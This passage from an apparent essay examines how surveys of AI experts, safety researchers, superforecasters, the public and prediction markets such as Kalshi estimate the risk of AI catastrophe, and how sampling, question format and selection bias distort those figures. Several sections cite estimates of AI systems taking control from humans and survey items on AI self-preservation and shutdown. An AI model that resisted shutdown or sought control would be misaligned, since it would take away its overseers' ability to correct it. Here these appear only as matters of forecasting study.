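| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

LEAP's experts give forecasts for 2050 and 2100 that are close to those of the tournament's AI experts if AI progress is rapid, and close to those of its superforecasters if progress is slow. Their overall forecast was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half of what the AI experts gave in 2022. One would expect the great progress in AI over the four years between to raise the figures, so the lower forecast suggests that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried, which fits with their EA ties. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LEAP also includes many economists and policy researchers,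 and its members may have become more confident that society can manage the risk.

The two sides in 2022 still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction when both assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Different views on how fast AI would advance could explain part of the disagreement, but a large part must have been about what very capable AI would do.

The institute's article highlights only the experts' medians on this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still much less worried about a catastrophe of that size. It does give medians for all three groups on a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of such an event at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest median, so they evidently have no general reluctance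 to predict harm from AI.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. The answers behind LEAP's 10% for rapid progress may be spread as widely as those behind the 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey. Even a single forecaster's uncertainty about the timing of the smaller disaster spans many years. If such an event happens at all, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

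The institute also calculated how much of each expert's total estimate for global catastrophes by 2100 was due to AI. The median share was about two thirds if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Panelists who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. This is another way opinions and definitions can get mixed up, since two people may expect the same pandemic, made with some help from AI, but only one of them may count it as an AI catastrophe.

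### Samples of the public

LEAP's public sample comes mostly from people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects through an online research platform. The institute first invited about 2,600 of them. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree, because it had too few of both. It weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race or ethnicity, income, education and party. The people in the sample may still enjoy forecasting more than most Americans do, because the weights don't adjust for that.

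The institute checked whether the public forecast less progress because of careless answers or poor understanding. It knew how accurately 832 of the participants had forecast events in an earlier project, so it compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. Neither half consistently expected more progress from AI than the other. This is decent evidence that bad forecasting by the public doesn't fully explain the gap between its forecasts and the experts', although skill at predicting next month's share prices may have little to do with skill at predicting AI.

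When an event is very unlikely, the format of the question can affect the estimate much more than the choice of respondents. In an experiment published in 2023, the institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction from AI in different formats. The median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference.

Sampling error is much smaller than the effect of the format. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the share who agree with a statement is typically within three percentage points of the true share. If two polling companies each drew such a sample with no nonresponse, the one using the first format would report that Americans see a 5% chance of extinction, and the one using the other format would report that they see almost none. A larger sample or raking would not help, because the format affects everyone who answers.

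The most likely explanation is that most people have no number in mind until they are asked for one. They have a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, and the format of the question affects how they express it. For someone typing a whole percentage, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times 1 in 15 million. The same person might write "one in a million" if asked for odds, so neither answer is a good measure of belief. Experts who have thought about the risk for years should be less sensitive to the format, though they have no past extinctions to guide them either.

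Comparisons between groups that answered the same question are more reliable than the individual figures, because some of the distortion cancels out. People are also more used to percentages in the range of the public's 35% and the experts' 62% for a major AI disaster. But if question format affects the public more than experts, a change in wording could widen or narrow the gap between them.

Open questions avoid suggesting a number or a danger, but they measure which dangers come to mind first, not how likely people think they are. Few people name AI when a pollster asks, without offering a list, what might wipe out humanity. Like O'Donovan's survey of researchers, such polls therefore don't contradict a high median in a survey of probabilities.

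Whether the public appears more or less worried about AI than experts can depend on the question. LEAP's public sample gave a major AI disaster a lower probability than experts or superforecasters did. But when the institute asked in spring 2026 about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 42% of the public expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters.

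### Votes mistaken for probabilities

The first version of LEAP's first report, released on 10 November 2025, contained a mistake of this kind. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best matched what had happened, rather than the probability of the scenario itself.

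A forecast of votes can be very different from a probability. Imagine a panelist who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance of coming true. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it does, and 15% of them to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, she expects a vote share of

$$0.10 \times 90\% + 0.90 \times 15\% = 22.5\%$$

which is more than twice her probability. The two numbers would be the same only if she expected the panel to be unanimous whatever happened. There was a second problem too. Panelists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in its description had come true.

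After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording before the end of the month. The mistake mattered because the report had contrasted the 23% with predictions by the heads of AI companies, as evidence that experts expect slower progress. The 23% reflects how the experts thought their colleagues would vote, though they may well expect slower progress themselves.

It also affects the comparison with the public, whose average answer was 26%. This was an exception, since the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. If the answers are read as probabilities, they suggest that ordinary Americans are slightly more confident of rapid progress than experts are. But they could equally mean that the public expects experts to be easily impressed.

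## Surveys of AI safety specialists and small forecasting teams

LEAP invited people from four kinds of work and gave each kind equal weight. Other studies mainly survey specialists in AI risk, or rely on a few skilled forecasters who know one another. These groups often give high probabilities of catastrophe. Specialists may see the danger more clearly because they have studied it, but many of them took up the subject because it already worried them.

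### Field's survey of 111 AI professionals

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers the most direct comparison between safety researchers and other AI professionals. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered, about one in ten. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts uses to draw up its invitation list. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the ERA fellowship, a summer programme in Cambridge. Field ran the survey during the fellowship, which funded it, and most of the safety researchers in his survey were fellowship participants.

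Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite its title, the paper doesn't report any probabilities of doom.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
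| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's averages for safety researchers almost certainly come from seven people, because all nine are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for instance). He gives the share of safety researchers as 9.3%, which would be about ten people out of 111, but the four career shares he reports (66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1%) match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

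Seven safety researchers are enough to show that the biggest gaps aren't due to chance. On whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points, nearly four times the typical random error for a group that small. The gap on self-preservation is well below that error. But most of the seven came from one fellowship, so their answers don't show what safety staff at Google DeepMind or Anthropic think.

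The results for the whole sample hardly depend on these seven respondents. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and without the seven the figure would still be about 75%. Respondents could agree with that statement without assigning a high probability to catastrophe. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

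Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and suggests that splitting the sample by career may reduce the problem. Splitting the sample stops the safety researchers from raising the academics' average, but it can't correct for worried academics answering more often than unworried ones.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with quite different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, compared with 70% of academics. The shares were 58% and 63% for scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but according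 to his results this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Safety researchers knew these ideas much better, but knew slightly less about the questionnaire's standard machine-learning concepts.

He concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but the well-informed group had only 20 to 26 members. It may also have included the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed, given their average of 1.29. If all seven were in the group, over 20% of its other members agreed.

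People may also read more about AI safety because they are already worried. Field's survey tested the effect of reading by assigning texts at random. Each person read a short excerpt by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner about the dangers of technology, or a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 22 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

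### The 21.5% from the MIT survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group of specialists, asking 272 experts about 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the University of Queensland ran the study, which news outlets reported in the summer and autumn of 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

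The organisers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They could track these invitations, which went to 826 people, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants (40% of the total) presumably nominated themselves on a public form or responded to outreach in professional networks, and no response rate exists for them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A university post counted only if it focused on those subjects, so the entry rule favoured people who study what can go wrong with AI.

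Participants rated the severity only of risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163 of the 272 rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that self-nominated participants may be more concerned than other experts, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own specialities. The second effect may show in their results. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, had the highest probability of catastrophe when only self-declared experts on them answered, but only tied for fourth when the whole panel picked three top concerns from the full list. The comparison is imperfect because concern and severity are different questions.

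The 21.5% is the mean probability that dangerous capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" measures, it falls to 12%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more damage than that every year.

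The 21.5% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance of extinction. It also can't be compared with the tournament's catastrophe figures, because those were for an event that kills about 800 million people.

The answer format may also have raised the figure. Participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A person with no firm view who spreads the points evenly gives catastrophe a 20% chance. Even with pragmatic measures, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, which may partly reflect a habit of giving every level a few points.

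Press reports differed in how many of these conditions they included. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave the full definition. In September, NDTV Profit mentioned the deaths and the $100 billion but left out the intangible harms and the assumption of no new measures. Midway through, its article linked to a story with a headline warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other reports quoted a figure of 10% from the same study, which was a threshold that 18 of the 24 risks each met or exceeded, not a forecast. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined risk.

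### Two surveys of safety organisations

Two earlier surveys asked safety researchers for probabilities of a much worse outcome. The first, in August 2020, went to 135 people at research organisations working on AI safety and governance, and to some independent researchers. The second, which a MIRI employee organised in May 2021, went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

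| | August 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 135 | about 117 |
| Replies | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| MIRI staff, among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The 2020 figures are for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes a catastrophe caused by misuse or by a war that AI made worse. The 2021 figures are for a future drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. (A second 2021 question, about doing too little technical safety research, had a median of 20% and a mean of 30%.) The median tripled in nine months, even though one would expect higher figures in 2020, the only year in which misuse counted.

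The choice of people accounts for part of the jump. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80% in 2021, and leaving them out would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. The answer format probably contributed too. In 2021 people supplied their own numbers, but in 2020 they chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The 2021 organiser had also discussed his own high estimates online shortly before the survey, so some respondents may have known them.

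He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did. Although he was an insider, he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake. Individual answers in 2021 ranged from 2% to 98%, so working in safety research is a poor predictor of someone's estimate.

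### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on short-range questions. In September 2022 it published estimates by 11 of its members on questions related to Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The team's aggregate probability that AI systems with goals of their own would take control from humans by 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

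In Samotsvety (2022), the organiser dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* remaining forecasts' odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%, whereas an ordinary average of the two forecasts would give 30%.

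Many of the members had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. To reduce the effect of any shared bias, the organiser also combined the forecasts of only the five who had not, which gave 14%. The full team's forecast was 25%, so the other six must have averaged about 38%, if one ignores the dropped forecasts. With the same method and question, the result is therefore roughly 14% or 38% depending on which of the two groups is counted.

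The gap is striking, but it comes from a team of 11 people. The movement may have influenced the 14% estimate too, because several of the five became more involved after joining the team. The team's record on short-range forecasts also doesn't show which subgroup is better at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

### Recruited by worry or persuaded by study

A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares surveys of AI safety researchers with polls of philosophers. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but citing them as evidence that most philosophers do would be misleading, because people who already believe have more reason to take up the subject.

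Who chooses to work on AI safety can strongly affect a survey of the field, even if no one's estimate changes. Suppose that, among 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 2%, for a mean of 4.8%. If 5% of the first group and 0.1% of the second go into safety work, the field gains 50 people from the first and 9 from the second, and a survey of these 59 finds a mean of 25.7%. If the nine later leave, the mean rises to 30%.

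People who doubt the risk may also say less about it. A researcher who thinks it negligible has little reason to write an essay giving a number. In the May 2021 survey, respondents with high estimates left far more comments on the substance of the questions than those with low estimates.

Members of a field also learn from each other, so their errors are related. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as the average of

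$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 44 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. A thousand people would add almost nothing, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Nobody has measured *ρ* for safety researchers, and the wide range of their answers shows that they don't simply copy one another. But several organisations pay people to develop and spread arguments that AI is dangerous, and hardly anyone does the same for the counterarguments, so most people who study the subject will have met more of the former.

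Someone could accept all of this and still think the specialists' estimates are the best available. Years of studying how AI systems fail should improve their judgement, and good arguments spread through a field by persuading people, just as bad ones can. Selection also affects the other groups. Skilled forecasters and machine-learning researchers who become convinced that the risk is serious may move into safety work, which makes their old profession look more sceptical even if nobody left in it has considered the question. Financial motives don't settle much, because people who build AI for a living have an interest in thinking it safe, while safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being taken seriously. Also, most of the academics Field surveyed had barely heard of instrumental convergence, so their doubts can't all have come from weighing the arguments and finding them weak.

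Social pressure may also push specialists' figures down. One participant in a 2020 survey of safety researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues might put at 10%. Someone answering in public might well have given a lower number.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Like the 2012–2013 poll, a single survey of safety researchers can't distinguish recruitment from persuasion. The survey in the example would have given the same result if the 59 people had entered the field at random with a mean estimate of 4.8% and reached 25.7% after some years of study.

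Estimates recorded before people enter the field would show whether it attracts people who are already worried or whether they become worried after joining. New entrants would already average 25.7% in the first case, but would start near 4.8% and rise in the second. A researcher could collect these estimates from applicants to fellowships like ERA, including rejected applicants, and ask everyone again each year. The researcher would have to keep asking people who leave the field, because if doubters left and were no longer surveyed, the average would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

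If people's risk estimates rise after they enter the field, they might still be responding to a wish to agree with colleagues rather than to better evidence. Paying people with no stake in the field to study the arguments could help test this. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project came close to such a test, and its sceptics hardly changed their estimates, but the organisers had chosen them for their doubts. An even better test would randomly assign people much longer readings than Field's.

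In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they considered one scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world, less likely than they had in their first year of working on AI safety or governance. This offers a little evidence that working in the field does not always strengthen people's fears. But the respondents were relying on memory, and many may have shifted their worry to other scenarios.

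Suspected selection doesn't always produce a visible skew. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists on a related subject, computers capable of subjective experience, and warned that their sample probably overrepresented people who find the idea plausible or important. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such minds will exist by 2050. A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers produced the same year. The two surveys didn't ask identical questions, so the match may be partly luck, but it is a reason to measure the skew in a specialist pool before adjusting for it.

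### Counting the same people twice

Journalists and researchers often collect published estimates into a list. The average of such a list depends on how many people in each group happened to publish a number. For example, a list might contain a survey of AI researchers at 5%, a group of superforecasters at 0.4%, and eight individual safety researchers who average 20%. The mean of the ten entries is 16.5%, but it falls to 8.5% if the eight safety researchers share one entry. The median of the full list is a worse summary, because eight of the ten entries come from the same community. A single essayist also counts as much as a survey of more than a thousand people.

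The same person can also be counted more than once. Samotsvety's organiser published his own estimate of 35% for an AI takeover by 2100, so a list that included both that figure and the team's 25% would count him twice. The team's 14% and 25% both draw on the same five people, so they aren't separate opinions either. In 2021 a public database held about 15 estimates of existential risk from AI, mostly from people at the organisations that received that year's survey. Some of these people may also have answered the survey, but its answers were anonymous, so nobody compiling a list could remove any duplicates.

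Larger surveys overlap too. Field and AI Impacts both wrote to NeurIPS authors, and the MIT panel included at least one person from MIRI, so agreement between such surveys is weaker confirmation than it seems. Giving each community a single entry removes most of the double counting, but someone must still decide where one community ends and how much weight to give its entry. In the invented list, the average rises from 8.5% to 11.4% if the safety researchers' entry counts for half instead of a third and the other two share the rest equally.

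## Kalshi: a market where every trader is identified

A prediction market weights each community by how much money its members stake, so nobody has to choose the weights. Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, checks who each trader is, so its records show what kind of people supplied the money. Two researchers used those records from the 2024 presidential election to test whether a very unrepresentative pool of traders had skewed the prices. They found little sign that it had, but the way a market corrects for a skewed pool would work much less well for an AI catastrophe.

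### From a price to a probability

Suppose a "yes" contract, which pays $1 if an event happens, costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects the contract to pay 50 cents on average, so she expects to make 10 cents by buying it. A trader who puts the chance at 30% would rather buy "no", which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, because he expects it to pay 70 cents on average. The price of "yes" rises as traders buy "yes" and falls as they buy "no", until the two balance.

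The resulting price is only roughly a probability, because traders differ in how much money they have and how much risk they will accept. But traders can profit by correcting its errors, which is an advantage over averaging survey answers. If enthusiastic supporters push a candidate's price up to 60 cents when the evidence supports 50%, a marginal trader can buy the other side for 40 cents and expect 50 cents back within weeks, even if she doesn't care who wins. She and others like her can keep buying until the error is too small to be worth correcting. Forsythe and colleagues proposed this in 1992 to explain how a small market at the University of Iowa gave accurate election prices with a narrow pool of traders.

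### What the identity check demands

Opening an account takes only an email address, but nobody can trade until Kalshi has verified their identity. Kalshi asks for a full name, date of birth, phone number and address, and the outside firm that checks identities may also ask for a passport, driving licence or social security number. Software accepts applicants, rejects them or refers them to Kalshi's compliance staff. Those who pass then go through a watchlist check for people under sanctions and politically exposed people, such as members of Congress. Each person may trade on only one account, according to Kalshi's *How do I open an account?*.

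The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, requires all this so that exchanges can detect fraud and insider trading, as Kalshi's *Regulated vs. Unregulated Prediction Markets* explains. The check prevents one person from posing as many traders, but it doesn't make the pool of traders representative. It may also keep out some well-informed people. If insider-trading rules covered a contract about AI, laboratory staff who knew of a dangerous result in an unreleased model might be unable to trade on it.

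Outsiders rarely see who trades on Kalshi. For a study of prediction-market users, Pew Research Center (2026) used data from Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, because Kalshi doesn't release this kind of data.

### The pool in 2024

Kalshi gave two academics data on its election markets, without names, for the month from 4 October 2024 to election day. During the campaign, prediction markets had put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did, and critics blamed the traders, many of them young men. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses the data to test that criticism. It is a working paper, and other researchers can't check the results without Kalshi's cooperation.

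The critics were right about who was trading. Men made up 86% of the traders and supplied 97% of the trading volume, though the study had to infer people's sex. Just over half of the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of citizens of voting age. The traders also tended to live in less Republican areas. The average zip code (US postal area) voted 49% Republican when weighted by population, 45% when weighted by number of traders, and 28% when weighted by the money they traded.

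These skews could have moved Trump's price in opposite directions. Men voted for him by 55% to 43%, so a mostly male pool of traders might have overpriced him, but so much money from Democratic areas might have pushed his price too low. In fact, 60% of the volume went to Republican positions.

That 60% mostly reflects the price of the Trump contract, which averaged about 57 cents on Kalshi over the month. When two people open a new contract at that price, one stakes 57 cents on Trump and the other stakes 43 cents against him, so 57% of the money is on Trump whatever their politics. It is more useful to look at which traders took which side.

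| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Republican positions | Change in that share if the home area is 10 points more Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 27% | +5.1 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 51% | +5.6 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 53% | +3.0 points |
| More than 100 | 5% | 93% | 63% | +0.8 points |

People who traded only once mostly backed Kamala Harris, and lost 56 cents per dollar traded. Crane and Strumpf think some were expressing support, while others may have liked the larger payout on the less likely winner. Among those who made more than 100 trades, the effect of local politics was too small to distinguish from zero, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to 2.4 points. At the upper end, the share of their money on Republican positions would have been about 5 points lower than for a group from politically average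 areas. The skew therefore had little, if any, effect on how the heavy traders bet.

### Traders without an opinion

Heavy traders seem to have ignored local politics mainly because about four fifths of their volume came from those who held substantial positions on both sides of the same contract. These traders profit from small differences in price and may have no view on who will win.

The remaining heavy traders mostly took one side, and their bets did follow local politics. Those from strongly Republican areas put a share of their money on Republican positions that was 20 percentage points higher than the share for those from strongly Democratic areas. Among people with ten or fewer trades, the gap was 31 to 37 points. Trading a lot evidently reduces partisanship among people who bet on an outcome, but doesn't remove it.

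Volume is a poor measure of a trader's influence on the price. A person who buys and sells the same contract all day may trade an enormous volume without pushing the price towards a belief about the election. The group responsible for 93% of the volume may therefore have had much less than 93% of the influence. Crane and Strumpf accept that they can't tell where Kalshi's price came from. Its heavy traders may have been keeping it in line with prices on other exchanges, whose traders they couldn't study. In that case the study shows that Kalshi's traders didn't distort the price, but not who worked out that Trump was the favourite.

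The most active traders, with more than 5,000 trades, paid prices implying that they would win 51.8% of the time, and they won 50.8%. Anyone who buys both sides about equally will win about half the time, so the closeness of these two figures may not reflect good judgement.

### Better than the polls, except for the House

The study compares forecasts using the Brier score, in which lower is better.

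| | National race | Seven battleground states | Nineteen Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |

Kalshi beat the poll-based models everywhere except in the House, where FiveThirtyEight did better in 20 of the 24 districts. The House contracts opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf suggest that too little money was at stake to attract people who would correct the prices, though they admit that the poor result could have been chance.

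The national result is much weaker evidence than it looks from the scores. A forecaster who said 57% for Trump every day would score 0.185, and one who said 50% would score 0.25. If Harris had won, the 57% forecaster would have scored 0.325 and the models would have looked better. Trump's victory was only 1.14 times as likely on a 57% forecast as on a 50% one, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the 57% forecast by only about 53 to 47. The battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won all seven and their results tend to move together.

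New York's election betting markets provide a longer record. Their favorite won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940, before modern polling existed. Crane and Strumpf traced 80 people whom newspapers had named as bettors in 1900. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. This supports the claim that an unrepresentative pool can produce good forecasts, although nobody knows how individual bettors' politics affected their bets.

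### How a skewed pool distorts a price

In the appendix to their paper, Crane and Strumpf set out when a skewed pool matters. Let *q* be the probability that a trader gives to an event and *p* the price. They assume that the trader buys *λ*(*q* − *p*) contracts, where *λ* is larger for people who commit more money. A negative number means taking the other side. Purchases and sales must balance, so the price is an average of beliefs weighted by money:

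$$p = \frac{\sum \lambda_i\, q_i}{\sum \lambda_i}$$

If traders judge the electorate partly by themselves, the resulting error in the price is approximately

$$\text{distortion} = S \times \rho \times \Delta$$

Here *Δ* is the gap between the average type of trader, weighted by money, and the average voter. *ρ*, the dependence of beliefs on type, is how far traders think the electorate resembles them. *S* is how much the chance of winning changes when the perceived electorate changes. If either *ρ* or *Δ* is zero, the price is not distorted. So even an extremely unrepresentative pool can give an undistorted price if the traders' forecasts don't depend on what kind of people they are.

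Take an invented election in which voters split evenly and each candidate has a 50% chance. Republicans hold 28% of the money in the market and Democrats 72%, so *Δ* is −0.22. Let *ρ* be 0.1, meaning that Republicans think 55% of voters are Republican and Democrats think 45% are. If each extra point of support adds five points to the chance of winning (*S* = 5), Republicans give their candidate 75% and Democrats give that candidate 25%. The price is

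$$0.28 \times 75 + 0.72 \times 25 = 39 \text{ cents}$$

which is 11 cents too low. The formula gives the same answer, since 5 × 0.1 × (−0.22) = −0.11.

Suppose traders like these hold only 7% of the weight, and people who correctly believe 50% hold the other 93%. The price becomes 0.07 × 39 + 0.93 × 50 = 49.2 cents, so the error is less than a cent. But suppose everyone must stake the same amount and only 5% of traders are free of the bias. The price is then 0.95 × 39 + 0.05 × 50, or about 39.6 cents, which is nearly as wrong as the 39 cents that biased traders would produce alone.

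The appendix also covers people who forecast directly from their own type. The bias then follows the same covariance formula as survey nonresponse, except that participation is weighted by money. This weighting can reduce a skew or make it worse. If the wealthiest traders are also the most biased, the price will be further from the truth than a simple average of everyone's beliefs.

### PredictIt and the $850 limit

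PredictIt, a small research-oriented exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, which Crane and Strumpf also analysed, 92% of traders whose sex was recorded were men. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, so politics affected how people bet. Trump won, though PredictIt's prices the day before the election implied only a 22% chance that he would.

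PredictIt's $850 limit is a plausible reason why politics mattered more there. A trader who was sure that the price was wrong could stake no more than an enthusiastic supporter could. In 2024, PredictIt's national Brier score of 0.219 fell between Kalshi's and the best poll-based model's. This also fits the explanation, but the evidence again comes from a single election.

The comparison is imperfect because PredictIt's data cover a whole campaign and record the party of individual traders, while Kalshi's cover a month and record only where people live. Only 239 of the 962 people in PredictIt's Trump–Clinton market had registered with a major party. The two exchanges may also have attracted different kinds of people, so the limit may not explain all of the difference.

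### A payout nobody can spend

Suppose an exchange offered a contract paying $1 if AI caused human extinction by 2100. A buyer would lose her money if humanity survived, and she couldn't collect if it didn't. Someone who put the chance at 50% would have no more financial reason to buy than someone who put it at 1%. In general, the most a buyer should pay for a $1 contract is *q* × *c* dollars, where *q* is the chance of the event and *c* is the share of the payout's present value that she expects to enjoy if it happens. The value of *c* is close to 1 for an election contract and zero for an extinction contract.

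A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive, but the exchange might have collapsed, or money might buy very little. If a buyer puts the risk at 10% but expects the $1 payout to be worth half its normal value, the contract is worth only 5 cents to her. The price would then understate her estimate by half, and nobody reading it would know how much to correct it.

She could still make money by selling the contract to someone more worried before the end. The price would then depend on what traders expected other traders to think, much as the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. If both worried and unworried traders expected worry to spread, the price could rise even if the danger had not changed.

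### Seventy-four years for 4%

Traders who think the price is too high have a different problem, which is that they may have to wait decades for a small gain. Suppose the contract costs 5 cents and a trader thinks the true risk is 1%. He can take the other side for 95 cents and expects it to be worth 99 cents on average, a gain of about 4%. On an election contract with a month left, the same mistake would be worth correcting, because 4% a month compounds to more than 60% a year. But if he has to wait until the end of 2100, the gain is less than 0.06% a year. An account paying 3% a year would turn the same 95 cents into about $8.50 by then.

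A nearer deadline only partly helps. If the contract had three years to run and the trader could earn 3% a year elsewhere, he would not correct the mistake until the price rose above 9 cents. An exchange could reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on money in open positions. He would then earn the interest plus the extra 4%, but if the deadline were 2100, he would probably die before he could collect.

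He could also sell early if the price fell towards 1 cent, but that would require other people to correct the price. Worried buyers might instead keep it at 5 cents, or push it up to 8, for years.

Cheap contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it in Kalshi's prices. The payout problem would push the price of a catastrophe contract down, while the lock-up problem and this bias could leave it too high. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, so the price could be too low or too high.

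Election markets can also remove bad traders, because someone who keeps backing a favourite candidate regardless of the price will lose money and may give up. A market on extinction by 2100 would lack this mechanism, since even a person who had traded on it for twenty years would not have seen an outcome. The money in such a market might also come from an unusual mix of people, since sport accounts for 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

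### Paying the pessimist first

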